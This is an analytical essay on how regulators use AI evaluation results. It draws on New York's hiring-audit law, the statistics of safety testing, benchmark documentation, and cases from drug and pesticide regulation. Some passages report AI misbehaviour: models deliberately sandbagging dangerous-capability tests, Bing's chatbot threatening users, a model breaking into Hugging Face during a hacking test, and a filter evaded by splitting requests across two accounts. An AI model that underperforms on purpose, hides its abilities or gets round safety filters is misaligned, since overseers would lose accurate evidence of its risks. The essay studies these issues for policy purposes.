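Supporters can answer part of this by backing the talks with sanctions and written records. In the filter example, the regulator would record what it asked, what the developer replied and promised to change, and when testers would try again. A false answer or a missed deadline could lead to a penalty, and the developer could use the same record to show that officials had changed their demands. British finance had a version of this check. Black saw early signs that the tribunal hearing appeals against the Financial Services Authority would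 expect the Authority to have told firms quite precisely what conduct it required.

The records would not help the public much if only the two parties could read them. Metcalf and colleagues want people affected by a system to have access to the documentation and a realistic chance of going to court. Ayres and Braithwaite would give an outside group, such as a trade union or an environmental organization, the same information and right to prosecute as the regulator, and a seat at the negotiations. For AI, that group would probably have to keep some details secret, because a full description of how to get past a filter would also help attackers.

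However, records may make companies less candid. If every answer could become evidence for a fine, lawyers will write the answers, and an engineer may hesitate to mention a fix that managers postponed. One compromise is to let technical staff talk freely and have both sides sign a summary before the regulator decides anything.

The summary should also say when the talks end. The regulator might write that it will restrict the product if requests split across two accounts still succeed more than 5% of the time on March 1. This would set a pass mark, but for an attack the regulator learned about from the developer's answers.

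## The view that results mostly justify or delay decisions

Suppose that on March 1, requests split across two accounts still succeed 9% of the time. The regulator had promised to restrict the product if the rate exceeded 5%. But an election is coming, and the minister does not want to switch off a chatbot that millions of voters use. So the regulator announces that the success rate has fallen from 40% to 9%, welcomes the progress and schedules another test for the autumn. The announcement is accurate, but officials would have left the product alone even at 15%.

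Sceptics think officials often use evaluation results to justify or delay decisions. Officials can do this without lying. If they restrict a popular product, its users will complain, and if they leave a dangerous one alone, they will have to explain themselves after an accident. They can cite a test report to defend either choice. If the sceptics are right, better tests will improve how officials explain their decisions more than the decisions themselves.

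### Checking as a ritual

The best-known argument of this kind is about auditing. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1999) describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when auditors began to check medicine, teaching and environmental performance as well as companies' accounts. Power attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and control.

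An auditor cannot watch every lesson or surgery. Power argues that auditors therefore tend to examine an organization's own system of checks, such as whether it has a policy and whether managers signed the forms. Organizations respond by producing records that are easy to audit. The audit reassures people even if nobody has learned much about the teaching or the surgery, which is why Power calls it a ritual. When a scandal shows that auditors missed something, governments often ask for more audits.

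An AI auditor could similarly confirm that a developer has a testing policy, ran its tests on schedule and had a manager approve the report, without finding out whether the filter stops attackers. Power's criticism applies less to the aviation officials in Downer's study, who had known the engineers for years and could check their judgments against a long safety record.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when such records reach a court. American civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination at work but were fairly vague about what employers had to do. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. Edelman called these "symbolic structures" because they show a commitment to the law whether or not they change who gets hired. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges came to accept these structures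 as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped to decide what the law required of them. In AI, "adequate" safeguards could similarly come to mean having a safety team and a published testing policy.

There is some evidence of a gap between AI companies' formal policies and their practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. It found that companies had increasingly adopted toolkits and guidelines for responsible AI, but staff often lacked the training and support to do the work well. This gap would follow from Edelman's argument, but a company that sincerely wanted to improve and had a small budget might show a similar one.

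### Too new to regulate with

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that AI companies describe evaluations in two ways that both help them avoid binding rules. In their voluntary safety policies, companies promise to add specific protections if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. These promises mean little unless the tests are reliable, so companies present the tests as rigorous science. When legislators propose binding rules, companies emphasize that the same science is young. In 2024, California was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

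Companies also help pay for the research that is meant to make the tests mature. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, have contributed to a fund that gives grants to independent researchers. Yew and Judge think this research makes the voluntary policies look more credible and lets legislators keep waiting for more research.

However, the companies' two claims do not contradict each other. A test can be good enough for a careful developer to pause a release because of it, and still be too unreliable to justify a fine. Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations are ineffective, and their evidence is mostly what companies have said and funded. It shows how an argument could serve a company's interests, but not whether legislators gave way because of it.

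In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) discuss politicians who ask for more evidence, such as Governor Gavin Newsom, who wrote when he vetoed SB 1047 that California's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Casper and colleagues want evidence too, but they object to a standard so high that governments cannot act until the harm has happened. They compare recent statements about AI with older ones about tobacco and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action.

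More importantly, Casper and colleagues argue that AI companies control much of the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and management choices that led to them. If legislators refuse to require disclosure until they have evidence of harm, they may never get that evidence, because the companies have it. Casper and colleagues therefore want the earliest rules to help governments find and study risks, and they list 15 goals for these rules.

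The comparison with tobacco is weaker evidence because it uses cases in which the danger turned out to be real, and people who asked for more evidence about imaginary dangers presumably sounded much the same. A fairer test is whether the person calling for more evidence can say which result would be enough, who will produce it and by what date. A minister who answers none of these questions is probably stalling, whereas answering all three makes a commitment that others can check.

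### Alarming results, then a release

Even supporters of evaluations worry about results that nobody acts on. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, notes that developers increasingly release models along with fairly alarming test results, which make no visible difference to the release. Leicht argues that if the results mean the model is dangerous, the testers should be trying to stop the release. If they are only an early sign of what later models may do, the dramatic presentation is misleading. In both cases the testers lose credibility, and opponents of regulation will be able to say that testers also worried about OpenAI's o1, which was released anyway and did no great harm.

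Developers may not mind alarming results, because reporting that a model could help hackers also advertises its capabilities. Leicht would like each evaluation to lead to a recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". Someone should also say whether the result concerns the present model or only the direction of progress. People could then check later whether the testers were right.

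Leicht may overstate how little the results matter. A developer that releases a model after a bad result may have added a filter in response, and outsiders will not always hear about the change. Leicht also writes that no jurisdiction requires models to achieve particular results before release. China's pass marks for chatbots come close to such a requirement, although officials there have let companies explain a low score or try again.

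### Local Law 144

So far the sceptics' evidence consists mostly of arguments and public statements. New York City's Local Law 144 allows a more detailed test of their view, because researchers and state auditors have examined what happened to the results.

The law took effect in July 2023 and covers software that makes hiring or promotion decisions or substantially helps employers make them. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary online and notify candidates.

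The audit compares people by sex and by race or ethnicity, using a number called the impact ratio. For each group, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of applicants whom the software lets through. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. Suppose the software screens 350 people:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 150 |
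| Let through | 80 | 45 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 30% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 |

If the software gives scores instead of letting people through, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, so the women's ratio of 0.75 would attract attention. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer meets the audit requirement whether it posts a ratio of 0.75 or 0.30, and even an employer with a perfect ratio breaks the law if it doesn't post the summary. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but Local Law 144 doesn't specify what should happen after a bad result.

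The ratio can also depend heavily on missing information. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's ratio would be 0.56. If it selected them, the women would have a higher selection rate than the men. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to early November 2024, and 83% of them lacked the sex or race of some applicants.

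### 18 of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour per employer searching for the documents the law requires. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The law was only about four months old, so these figures may not hold today.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might think the law does not apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

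An employer may have a financial reason to hide an audit it has paid for. At the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, a year without posting costs $547,500. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.75 could help the plaintiff. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some of their clients had bought an audit and then declined to post it.

Many employers and software vendors published audit results that could embarrass them. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they collected. In an earlier, smaller collection, Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, which is what one would expect if employers hid their worst results. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted in the 53%.

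Some of the audits fit Edelman's argument very well. At least one used computer-generated random scores for invented applicants. With enough invented applicants, random scores will produce a ratio near 1 for any software, however biased. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor said a tool had failed. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features. So some companies told customers and job seekers that their products had passed, although the law has no pass mark.

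### What the city did with the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had a workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office, though it could have.

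The 17 potential problems concern compliance with Local Law 144, including audit quality, auditor independence and whether companies had posted the results properly. They do not show that any software discriminated.

The department relied mainly on complaints from the public, but people had trouble getting complaints to it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these bias audits and would presumably benefit from stricter enforcement.

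The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is not very reassuring, because it rarely looked for them. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

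The sceptics are right that New York City required evaluations and then did very little with them. But symbolic use, which researchers have found in other agencies, involves citing the results, and the city's officials seem to have mostly ignored them. The clearer cases of symbolic use in New York come from the vendors and auditors who advertised passing results.

### Who else can use a published audit

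Defenders of evaluation can reply that New York shows only how one city enforced one law. Misdirected phone calls and an unused workbook are ordinary administrative failures that a better-run department could fix. Legislators could fix other weaknesses. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law should cover software according to its purpose, regardless of how much weight an employer claims to give it. They also suggest a common repository for audits and a minimum acceptable ratio. With those changes, officials would know which employers had not filed and which results were too low.

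The law may also have changed some employers' behavior without any official reading an audit. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, in order to comply. The company was avoiding the audit, so no impact ratio influenced its decision.

Other people can use published results that a regulator has ignored. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black tracked down five companies' results for *NYC AI Audit Law*, an article in a trade publication. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union compiled lists of employers that had posted audits, and the 32 companies the department reviewed came from their publications. The Comptroller's staff then used the same companies to show how much the department had missed. Gerchick and colleagues turned the audits into a public dataset and drew up ten recommendations for future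 laws.

Courts could use the audits too. Wright and colleagues describe this as a risk that employers take when they publish, but report no case of it. The more useful an audit is to a rejected applicant's lawyer, the more reason an employer has to hide it. Legislators could shield employers from liability for what an audit reveals, but then applicants would lose the evidence. They could instead make hiding an audit more expensive than losing a lawsuit, which would require larger fines and a department that looks for missing audits.

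None of this helps when results stay secret. Yew and Judge point out that Britain's AI Security Institute often does not disclose what it found or whether companies acted on it, citing security and intellectual property. Journalists and legislators cannot use undisclosed results, and they are unlikely to find out if officials ignored them.

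## Can present tests support a legal conclusion?

The three views differ first on how much a test result can prove. If a result is to decide a case, the test must be valid enough to support the legal conclusion. An official who only wants to question a developer can use a weaker test, because an odd score is still a reason to ask about it. Sceptics would add that weak tests suit officials who have already made up their minds, because the results can be interpreted to fit their decision.

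Test results can settle narrow questions, such as how accurate Workado's detector is, but showing compliance with a legal duty to keep the risk of serious cyberattacks "acceptable" requires much more.

### From a score to a legal finding

Suppose testers give a model 100 exercises in breaking into practice networks, and it completes three. The developer says that the risk is therefore acceptable. To agree, the regulator has to accept four inferences:

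1. A model that completes only three of the exercises has little ability to break into networks.
2. A model with little ability would be of little use to people who attack real networks.
3. If it is of little use to them, it will cause little harm.
4. That amount of harm is acceptable under the law.

The low score may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's ability. With better tools or a week of trial and error, a criminal might get the same model to complete 30 exercises. A developer that wants to avoid regulation can also deliberately make a model underperform, which is known as sandbagging. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Both models did, while their scores on harmless tests held up.

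Scores can also be too high. In 2023 GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming puzzles from before September 5, 2021, but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. Another system that seemed to recognize collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to spot the drain that doctors insert to treat them. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre but write in their own names, found these cases in a review of about 100 studies. They collected the studies by following citations from well-known critiques, so their review shows what can go wrong with benchmarks but not how often.

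Even a fair measure of a model's ability would not show what people can do with the model. A practice network may have nobody defending it, which makes the exercise easier than a real attack. But real attackers have skills of their own, and a model that fails alone might save an expert days of work. Tests in other fields also differ from the work people do. Bar exam questions are unlike lawyers' daily work, and Eriksson and colleagues cite a study that found no benchmarks for the tasks doctors most urgently wanted AI to do.

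How much harm a model causes depends on facts outside the model, such as how many criminals use it, what they could have done without it, and whether they break into a hospital or an abandoned website. An experiment with a control group can measure how much the model helps people, but not how many of them will use that help to commit crimes.

Small doubts about each step in an argument add up. An official who is 90% sure that the tests measure ability, 90% sure that ability predicts usefulness and 90% sure that usefulness predicts harm should be only about 73% sure of the whole argument.

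No experiment can determine whether a model's risk is acceptable. Two officials may agree that a model would lead to two extra serious attacks a year and still disagree about whether its benefits to everyone else make that acceptable. A legislator, a regulator or a court has to decide.

### What 1,000 clean trials prove

Even a good test that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose testers ask a medical chatbot 1,000 questions and get no dangerous answers. If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>. At a failure rate of 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. A chatbot with a higher rate would very probably have failed at least once, but one with a lower rate could have passed. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. For any large number *n* of trials without a failure, the bound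 is about 3/*n*.

At a rate of 0.3%, the chatbot could give up to 30,000 dangerous answers a day if people use it 10 million times a day. The real number could be much lower, even zero, but 1,000 trials cannot show that.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
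| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

A computer can ask millions of questions, but a person or a program also has to grade the answers. A grader that is wrong once in 1,000 answers would make far more mistakes than the chatbot does in the lower rows of the table.

The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what people ask, which they seldom are. Before a release there are no conversations with the new model to draw from, so testers write new questions or reuse old ones. According to Eriksson and colleagues, many benchmarks take their material from crowd workers, trivia sites and Reddit. Most cover only text, safety tests are almost entirely in English, and many consist of single questions rather than conversations.

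Suppose that in 1% of real uses, people describe their symptoms over 20 messages, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in half of those conversations. If the test leaves them out, the chatbot could pass all 1,000 trials and still give dangerous advice 50,000 times a day, above the supposed limit of 30,000.

The trials must also be independent. Testers can produce 1,000 questions by writing 20 and making 50 versions of each with different names and details. If the chatbot treats all 50 versions of a question alike, the test has only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

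Attackers look for a request that works and then repeat it, as in the earlier filter example, so their questions are not random either. Red-teamers also look for weak points, so the failure rates they find can be much higher than those ordinary users would see. Developers can get a more representative sample from real conversations after release, but by then some users have already received the dangerous advice.

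### Missing details and missing subjects

Regulators could allow for some of these weaknesses if test reports described them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with a few settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had published results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers reported none.

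Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers usually had no second result to compare. Where the researchers could compare several organizations' scores on the same measure, 94 of 181 groups differed by more than 5%, the study's threshold. The share falls to 7.2% of all pairs that more than one party had reported on. For GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark, published scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. With a pass mark of 90%, the model would have passed or failed depending on which report the regulator read.

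A score can be correct even if the test settings are unreported, and a regulator with legal powers can demand them. Safety benchmarks also had more independent reporting than other benchmarks. Developers were the only source in 0.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed technical evaluators, engineers and policy specialists in early 2026. Nearly all the technical evaluators asked whether they could repeat a test. The policy specialists all cared about who had reported a result, and they said people in policy have little time to piece together technical details. The researchers therefore built a website with a plain-language view. If a report lacks the settings, readers see a sentence saying that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. The site does not rate models as passing or failing.

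Full documentation does not help if the tests cover the wrong subjects. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared six public benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to consider. They had an AI model sort all 194,955 questions, after checking its judgments against experts' on a sample of 597. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions dealt with the tendency to make things up and 31.2% with unreliable performance (a question could count toward both). Across all six benchmarks, only 31 questions concerned cyberattacks and 17 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or the ability to do AI research.

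Even the large numbers are less impressive than they look, because most of the questions on making things up are ordinary exam questions. The study counted them on the grounds that a wrong answer is a false statement, but the error may only reflect a lack of knowledge.

However, the study left out coding benchmarks and the specialized tests that developers run privately or commission from outside firms, so some developers may still test for the neglected dangers. OpenAI's model, for example, was taking a hacking test when it broke into Hugging Face. The study's narrower finding is still useful to a regulator because it means that a developer cannot show it has assessed the risks in the Code by handing over its scores on the best-known public benchmarks.

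### Results that go out of date

In New York City, an employer can rely on a bias audit for up to a year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether results for commercial language models last that long. The models played a venture capital investor and decided whether to fund a start-up and how much to give it. Each comparison used the same business pitch but varied the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all.

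Within the year, developers had retired two of the four models in the 2025 test, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same name, but its biases had changed. Its bias toward founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the investment amount, and an advantage for founders with French names disappeared. If nothing had changed, a joint test of nine such effects would have shown a difference this large only about 0.5% of the time. But none of the nine changes was statistically significant on its own under the strictest test, and Facchini had not recorded which version of the model was tested in 2025. The study therefore cannot show what OpenAI changed, if anything.

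The general finding was more stable than the numbers. On the original pitch, every model favored elite universities every time. But in DeepSeek's newer model, the preference shifted toward whether founders got funded and away from how much they received. The gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts given to funded founders shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. A regulator that tracked only the amounts would have recorded an improvement.

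None of the companies promised more than six months' notice before retiring a model, and Google promised none for its stable models. OpenAI and Mistral each had a policy of six months' notice but gave three months in the cases Facchini could check. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, and labeling every answer with the version that produced it. Auditors could also test a developer's successive models for biases that persist. An organization that runs a downloaded model on its own computers largely avoids the problem because it decides when to change the model.

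The study covers one task with invented founders, and a preference for elite universities is not discrimination on a protected ground. It does not show how long a hiring audit stays accurate, but it gives New York a reason to doubt that the period is always a year. Test reports seldom include a warning that their results may go out of date. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models and found none that stated when its findings would expire.

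### Making developers state their assumptions

Laws often require an evaluation without setting the result a model must reach. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* notes that the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not specify which tools to use or what score a model needs. NIST's voluntary framework likewise calls for documented tests and measures but sets no standard for passing. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies and found that they generally called for an assessment but did not consistently specify when or how it should be done, or by whom.

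Legislators have a good reason not to write specific tests into law, because a test might be obsolete before the law takes effect. But someone then has to work out what a result proves. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that the developer do this first, by publishing and justifying each assumption that connects its tests to its claim of safety. Outside experts would then review the justifications. The developer would have to stop development if the experts found them inadequate or if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger.

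Take the model that completed three of 100 hacking exercises. Its developer would have to defend three main assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the exercises could not succeed at a real attack by some other route.
- The testers got the model to do its best.

Officials can challenge specific items on a list like this. The developer in the earlier filter example had in effect assumed that 20 techniques covered what attackers would try, and the attack through two accounts proved that assumption wrong.

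Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify such assumptions when the danger is misuse by people. Experts can find out what criminals are likely to try, and testers can work with a version of the model that has no safeguards. But Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way at present to justify the assumptions for models that act on their own. Such a model might find a way to cause harm that no human has considered, or hide its abilities during the test. Predictions about future models also require the assumption that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop, which they say nobody can robustly justify.

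This makes the proposal much stricter than it sounds. If no developer can justify the assumptions about models acting on their own, a regulator that applied the rule fully would have to halt the development of advanced AI. Some supporters would welcome that, but a legislator who only wanted clearer test reports might be surprised. The experts would also have to decide how good a justification must be, which is another open-textured question. And developers could fill their lists with generalities. Twelve of the 20 reports in Staufer and colleagues' survey already stated some assumptions, but typically at a high level, without connecting them to particular choices of method.

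### What tests can settle now

Tests can establish danger more easily than safety, because a successful attack proves more than a failed one. A regulator needs only one convincing demonstration to show that a model can write working malicious software. It hardly matters if the model memorized the software, because a criminal could use it anyway.

Present tests can answer legal questions about what a particular version did under stated conditions. They can show whether a known attack gets past a filter, whether a chatbot produces content on forbidden topics, or whether hiring software selected fewer women than men from a given group of applicants. Running the same test before and after a fix can show whether the fix reduced failures. Tests can also check whether a system stays within a maximum failure rate, if the rate the law allows is practical to measure. About 300 representative trials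 without a failure are enough to support a conclusion that the system fails no more than once in 100 trials.

Present tests cannot show that a model has no dangerous abilities, that it will behave well over months of acting on its own, or that the risk of a catastrophe is acceptable. On these questions, the outcome may depend less on the score than on who bears the burden of proof. When a test is inconclusive, the model stays off the market if the developer must prove it is safe, but can be released if the regulator must prove it is dangerous.

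## What studies of regulators in older fields found

Officials who regulate drugs, pesticides and telephone companies also have to make decisions from uncertain test results. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied this process by interviewing the people involved, reconstructing individual cases and counting decisions.

### What makes research useful to officials

Weiss and two colleagues at Columbia University, Michael Bucuvalas and Laurie Bauman, interviewed 155 senior officials at federal, state and local mental health agencies in the United States about their responses to social research. Weiss and Bucuvalas concluded that officials asked two questions about a study. The first was whether they could trust it, either because the researchers had worked carefully or because the findings matched what the officials already knew. The second was whether it would help them, either by pointing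 to something they could do or by challenging how their agency worked.

The two grounds for trust could partly replace each other. Officials cared less about a study's quality when it confirmed their expectations than when it surprised them. Similarly, a regulator who considers a developer careless might accept a poorly documented test that the developer's model fails, but ask for every test setting if the model passes.

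Weiss found that staff at mental health agencies mostly relied on their accumulated knowledge and judgment. Research influenced them if it had already become part of how they understood a problem and what they could do about it. This conceptual use is hard to trace, because an official may no longer remember which study an idea came from. However, these agencies mainly fund and run services, so their staff had less reason than regulators to worry about how a company's lawyers would attack their use of a study.

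### Conflict, pressure and a ban on pesticides

Schrefler (2010), in *The Usage of Scientific Knowledge by Independent Regulatory Agencies*, argued that researchers should identify the conditions that lead regulators to use knowledge in different ways. Schrefler's doctoral thesis, *The role of economic analysis in the decision-making process* (2011), proposes two such conditions, which are how much conflict surrounds a decision and how far analysis can solve the problem. Schrefler used the combinations of the two to predict when a regulator would use economic analysis to solve the problem, to argue for a position, to gain legitimacy, or not at all.

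Schrefler then reconstructed three decisions that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, took between 2005 and 2010. Ofcom mostly used economic analysis instrumentally when conditions suited that use, but other conditions led to strategic and symbolic uses. Earlier researchers had described instrumental use as extremely rare, so even three cases are useful evidence against that claim. But all three come from one regulator, and an economic question about a telephone market is probably easier to answer than how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

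*Explaining Differences in Scientific Expertise Use* (Rimkutė, 2015) uses a different pair of conditions: how much pressure outsiders put on an agency, and how well the agency can produce scientific work. The table shows how Rimkutė expected an agency to use its expertise in each case.

| | Weak outside pressure | Strong outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong scientific capacity | Solve the problem | Support the position of whoever the agency depends on most |
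| Weak scientific capacity | Protect its own reputation and influence | Repeat what other bodies have concluded |

Rimkutė tested only the combination of strong pressure and strong capacity, using the EU's restrictions on neonicotinoids, a widely used family of insecticides that may harm bees. In April 2012 the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks but does not make the rules, to review the insecticides. EFSA published its conclusions in January 2013, and the Commission proposed restricting three of them. Fifteen member states voted in favor, eight voted against and four abstained, short of the required majority. The Commission adopted the restrictions anyway and said it was relying on EFSA's science.

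From the official record, this looks like a clear case of instrumental use. Rimkutė compared the record with interviews with ten scientific experts, five from universities and five from industry. Laboratory studies, mostly by academics, showed that certain doses harmed bees, while field studies paid for by the manufacturers found no unacceptable risk. The Commission asked EFSA to take account of forthcoming guidance that set stricter standards for field studies. Most of the manufacturers' data came from studies that followed the older guidelines and failed the new standards, so EFSA left those studies out of its conclusions. EFSA published its conclusions six months before the guidance became final in July 2013. The US Environmental Protection Agency could use many of the same studies, chose not to exclude any type of evidence, and kept the insecticides on the market.

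Rimkutė concludes that EFSA used the evidence to support the position of the bodies it depended on, above all the Commission, which was under pressure from environmental groups and beekeepers. About 2.6 million people had signed a petition for a ban. Rimkutė calls this "substantiating" use, which corresponds to what Weiss's successors call symbolic use.

There are reasons to be careful with this conclusion. Half of the interviewees worked for an industry that was losing sales, although Rimkutė checked their account against documents. The stricter standards may also have been justified, since laboratory studies have more statistical power and a field study with few hives can miss real harm. Finally, Rimkutė picked a case whose conditions should produce this kind of use, so it cannot show how often agencies behave this way.

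But the case does show that officials can do much to decide an outcome by choosing which tests count, without anyone falsifying a result. This is partly why supporters of pass marks want regulators to set the standard before testing starts. EFSA applied a draft standard to studies that companies had already finished.

### When the FDA overrules its advisers

Researchers can look for wider patterns where a regulator makes many similar decisions. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug or medical device may go on sale, it sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the trial results in public and vote. The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice.

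*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined all 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which a committee voted. The FDA's final action went against the vote in 22% of cases. The agency was more likely to disagree when the committee was divided and when the vote concerned the safety of a product rather than a new approval. Disagreement was not associated with media coverage, statements by members of the public or committee members' conflicts of interest.

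The FDA was stricter than its advisory committees after 23% of favorable votes and less strict after 19% of unfavorable ones, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). The FDA was the stricter side in three-quarters of all disagreements, but that share exaggerates how cautious it was relative to its advisers, because committees voted in favor far more often than against.

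*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered only drugs and a later period, 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with a decision, 88% matched it. Some would have matched by chance, because both the committees and the FDA say yes most of the time. For new drugs, about 62% of votes and decisions would have agreed even if they were unrelated.

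Whether the FDA looks stricter than its advisory committees depends on how long after the vote researchers count approvals. A year after the vote, the FDA had not yet approved 15% of the new drugs that committees supported, and it had approved 12% of those they opposed. By November 2022, it had approved 142 of the 147 drugs with a favorable vote and 20 of the 60 with an unfavorable one. Among approved drugs, the typical wait was 74 days after a favorable vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one. Many companies may have submitted new data in the meantime, so a late approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA overruled the committee.

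The FDA may also have information that the public lacks. In 2019 a committee voted 8 to 5 to delay approving the cancer drug selinexor until a larger trial was complete. The FDA approved it that July, relying partly on confidential early data from the larger trial. One committee member objected that the agency should have waited until everyone could see the data.

The match between votes and decisions fits instrumental use but does not prove it. Daval and colleagues point out that the committees may persuade the FDA or may only predict what it was going to do, since both look at the same trials. The FDA could also arrange a committee to favor the decision it wants. A study of 88 meetings, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (2024), bears on this last possibility. About half of the participants were temporary members. The majority vote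 among temporary members matched the FDA's later decision in 87.5% of cases, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, a difference that could be due to chance.

The FDA also chooses whether to consult a committee. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. If officials avoid consulting committees when they expect unwelcome advice, the rate of agreement can stay high while the advice loses influence. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (2026), a review of earlier studies, takes roughly this view, interpreting the results of Daval and colleagues as a sign that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. Daval and colleagues also mention more ordinary explanations, such as the cost of meetings and the disruption of the pandemic.

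The FDA cites favorable votes in public, as it did when it authorized a COVID-19 vaccine for children. A vote can therefore influence a decision and later help justify it, and counting votes cannot distinguish between these two uses.

### Drug companies that follow the regulator's advice

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the EU, advises companies on how to design their trials before they have any final results. For example, it can advise on whether a trial will last long enough or compares the drug with the right treatment. The agency charges a fee and answers within 70 days, and its advice is not legally binding. *EMA Scientific Advice* (Gravanis, 2024) explains that a company may ask whether its planned studies would be adequate, but not whether its existing results are good enough.

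Hofer and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*, checked whether companies followed the agency's advice and what happened to them. For applications from 2008 to 2012, they compared the main trials' outcome measures, comparison treatments and statistical methods with what the agency had recommended. The agency had found the original trial plan inadequate in 79 of the 118 applications the researchers could assess.

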